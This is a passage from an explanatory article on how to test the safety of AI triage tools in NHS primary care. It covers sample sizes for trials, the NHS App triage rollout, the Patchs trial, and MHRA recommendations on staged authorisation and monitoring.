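A direct comparison needs many more patients. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

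n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of people in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 1.3% and 0.65%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0193 / 0.0000423, or about 3,600. The expected result would be about 47 serious illnesses in one group and 23 in the other.

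The table applies the formula to other comparisons. The last two rows assume that 3% of contacts become seriously ill, as in Yorkshire.

| Comparison | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.3% missed against 0.65% | 3,600 told to stay at home |
| 0.1% missed against 0.05% | 47,000 told to stay at home |
| Sensitivity of 74% against 64% | 330 seriously ill, from about 11,000 contacts |
| Sensitivity of 74% against 69% | 1,280 seriously ill, from about 43,000 contacts |

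A study that finds no significant difference between two advisers has not shown that they are equally safe, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that a new adviser's miss rate is at most 1.5 times that of one whose rate is 1.3%, researchers would need about 4,800 people told to stay at home in each group, even if the two rates were equal.

Counting missed cases only among people told to stay at home can also mislead, because the adviser decides who those people are. An adviser that kept only its healthiest patients at home would have a very low rate of missed cases. It is safer to divide missed cases by all contacts and to report over-triage as well. In Yorkshire, the 310 missed patients were 0.77% of all callers. A trial would need about 6,100 contacts in each group to detect a halving of that rate. If only 49% of the people offered the chatbot used it, the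 difference between the groups would shrink, and the trial would need about 30,000 in each.

A test needs far fewer patients if both advisers judge the same ones. Suppose that, of all seriously ill patients, the chatbot catches 15% whom the nurses miss, and the nurses catch 5% whom the chatbot misses. The gap in sensitivity is then 10 percentage points, and about 155 seriously ill patients would be enough to detect it, compared with about 660 in two separate groups. The patients can follow the nurses' advice while the chatbot's stays hidden. Such a test shows which adviser judges better, but not what patients would have done with the chatbot's advice.

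### AI triage in the NHS App

England plans to give an AI triage tool to far more people than any of these tests require. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* (July 2026) sets out a plan for the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all NHS App users by April 2028. The first 200,000 are in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). The tool asks about the patient's problem, adapts its questions to the answers and can request photographs, so it is not strictly text-only.

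Accounts differ on who gives the advice. HTN describes a tool that summarises the problem for a clinician, who reviews the summary before the practice contacts the patient by telephone or text message. According to NHS England, the tool either directs patients to a service, such as a pharmacy, A&E or self-care, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. This difference affects the choice of baseline. If a clinician reads every request, the clinician and the tool should be tested together. If some patients go straight to self-care advice, the tool is their adviser, and the emergencies it misses should be measured separately.

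The published result of the trial, at a GP practice in Sussex, is a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the telephone, with no loss of patient satisfaction. NHS England's announcement gave no figures for accuracy or safety and no plan for measuring them. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* adds that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the telephone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell.

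The queue can get shorter while the practice's workload grows. If 100 people used to queue and 71 do now, but another 50 send requests through the app, the practice has 121 requests to deal with. The practice is also rural, with 23,000 patients across four sites, so its results may not hold in London.

There is still a reasonable case for the tool. People who give up on a telephone queue may go without care, and an adviser that reaches them could prevent harm even if it is less accurate than a nurse. HTN reports that Ragu Rajan, a GP at the Sussex practice, said in a video shared by the NHS Transformation Directorate that letting patients explain what they need in their own time gives staff a clearer picture before they respond. Patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways. La Capital's *El Reino Unido avanza con IA en la atención primaria* (2026) reports that the health secretary,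 James Murray, told the BBC that AI would not decide whether patients can see a doctor. If that holds, patients who would have had an appointment should lose little. Whether it holds depends on how many people directed to a pharmacy or self-care still ask for an appointment.

Researchers are evaluating AI triage in the NHS, but their study will not settle whether it is safe. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent study by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe. The study uses interviews, workshops and a literature review to examine how practices use such tools, who might lose access and how AI triage could work in the NHS App. This should help with problems that accuracy figures miss, such as forms that time out before a patient has finished. But the study does not focus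 on performance measures, and Shaw and colleagues write that how AI's errors compare with human triage "merits further research". They expect to finish by the end of January 2027, a little over halfway through the app's first year of expansion.

A trial of another product is closer to a fair comparison. *AI triage in general practice* (2024) is the registry entry for a study, led by Benjamin Brown at the University of Manchester, of Patchs, an online system through which patients send written requests to their GP practice. The researchers planned to randomly assign at least 20 practices to use an AI feature that flags urgent requests and at least 20 to continue without it, and to collect at least 2,928 urgent or emergency requests. The main outcome is the share of those requests that staff completed late. The trial was due to end in April 2026, and the registry entry, last edited in November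 2024, lists no results.

Delay is a sensible outcome to measure for a tool meant to move urgent requests up the queue. But practice staff decide which requests count as urgent, and staff with the AI feature can see its flags. If the AI and the staff both classify a heart attack as indigestion, the request is left out of the delay calculation. Linking the requests to hospital and death records would reveal such cases.

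NHS England could turn the NHS App's expansion into a randomised trial by choosing at random which practices receive the tool first. Nobody has published how often GP triage misses a serious illness in this setting, but if it happens in one request per 1,000, detecting a rise to 1.5 per 1,000 would take about 78,000 requests in each group. The first 200,000 patients might send that many between them, but they would make up only about nine practices the size of the Sussex one. With so few practices, differences between neighbourhoods could easily hide a difference between services. Introducing the tool in random order across the rest of England before April 2028 would involve far more practices without delaying anyone's access beyond the existing deadline.

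### What the regulator asks for

Existing rules treat some triage software as a medical device. The feature in the Patchs trial, for example, carries the UKCA mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets UK requirements. But when a national commission on AI in healthcare asked for evidence, 61% of respondents thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, HTN reports.

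The commission published its recommendations to the MHRA in September 2026. It proposed that new AI models should start under close supervision and be given fuller authorisation once they have performed safely in real use. It also recommended continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information about each device and stronger enforcement powers. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but they are not yet binding on developers.

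The MHRA's announcement of the recommendations includes no minimum sensitivity and no baseline for triage tools. Staged authorisation would need both, because a supervisor has to know what counts as passing.

Continuous monitoring suits products whose developers keep changing the model, because a pass for one version is weak evidence about the next. It detects large failures well but is poor at detecting small ones. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 requests a month and normally misses ten serious illnesses. If an update doubled that to 20, the regulator could notice within a month, because chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one month in 300. If the update raised it to 13, one month's data would provide almost no evidence of a change, since chance produces 13 or more about one month in five. To detect even the larger failure that quickly, somebody would have to link the tool's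 advice to hospital and death records every month.
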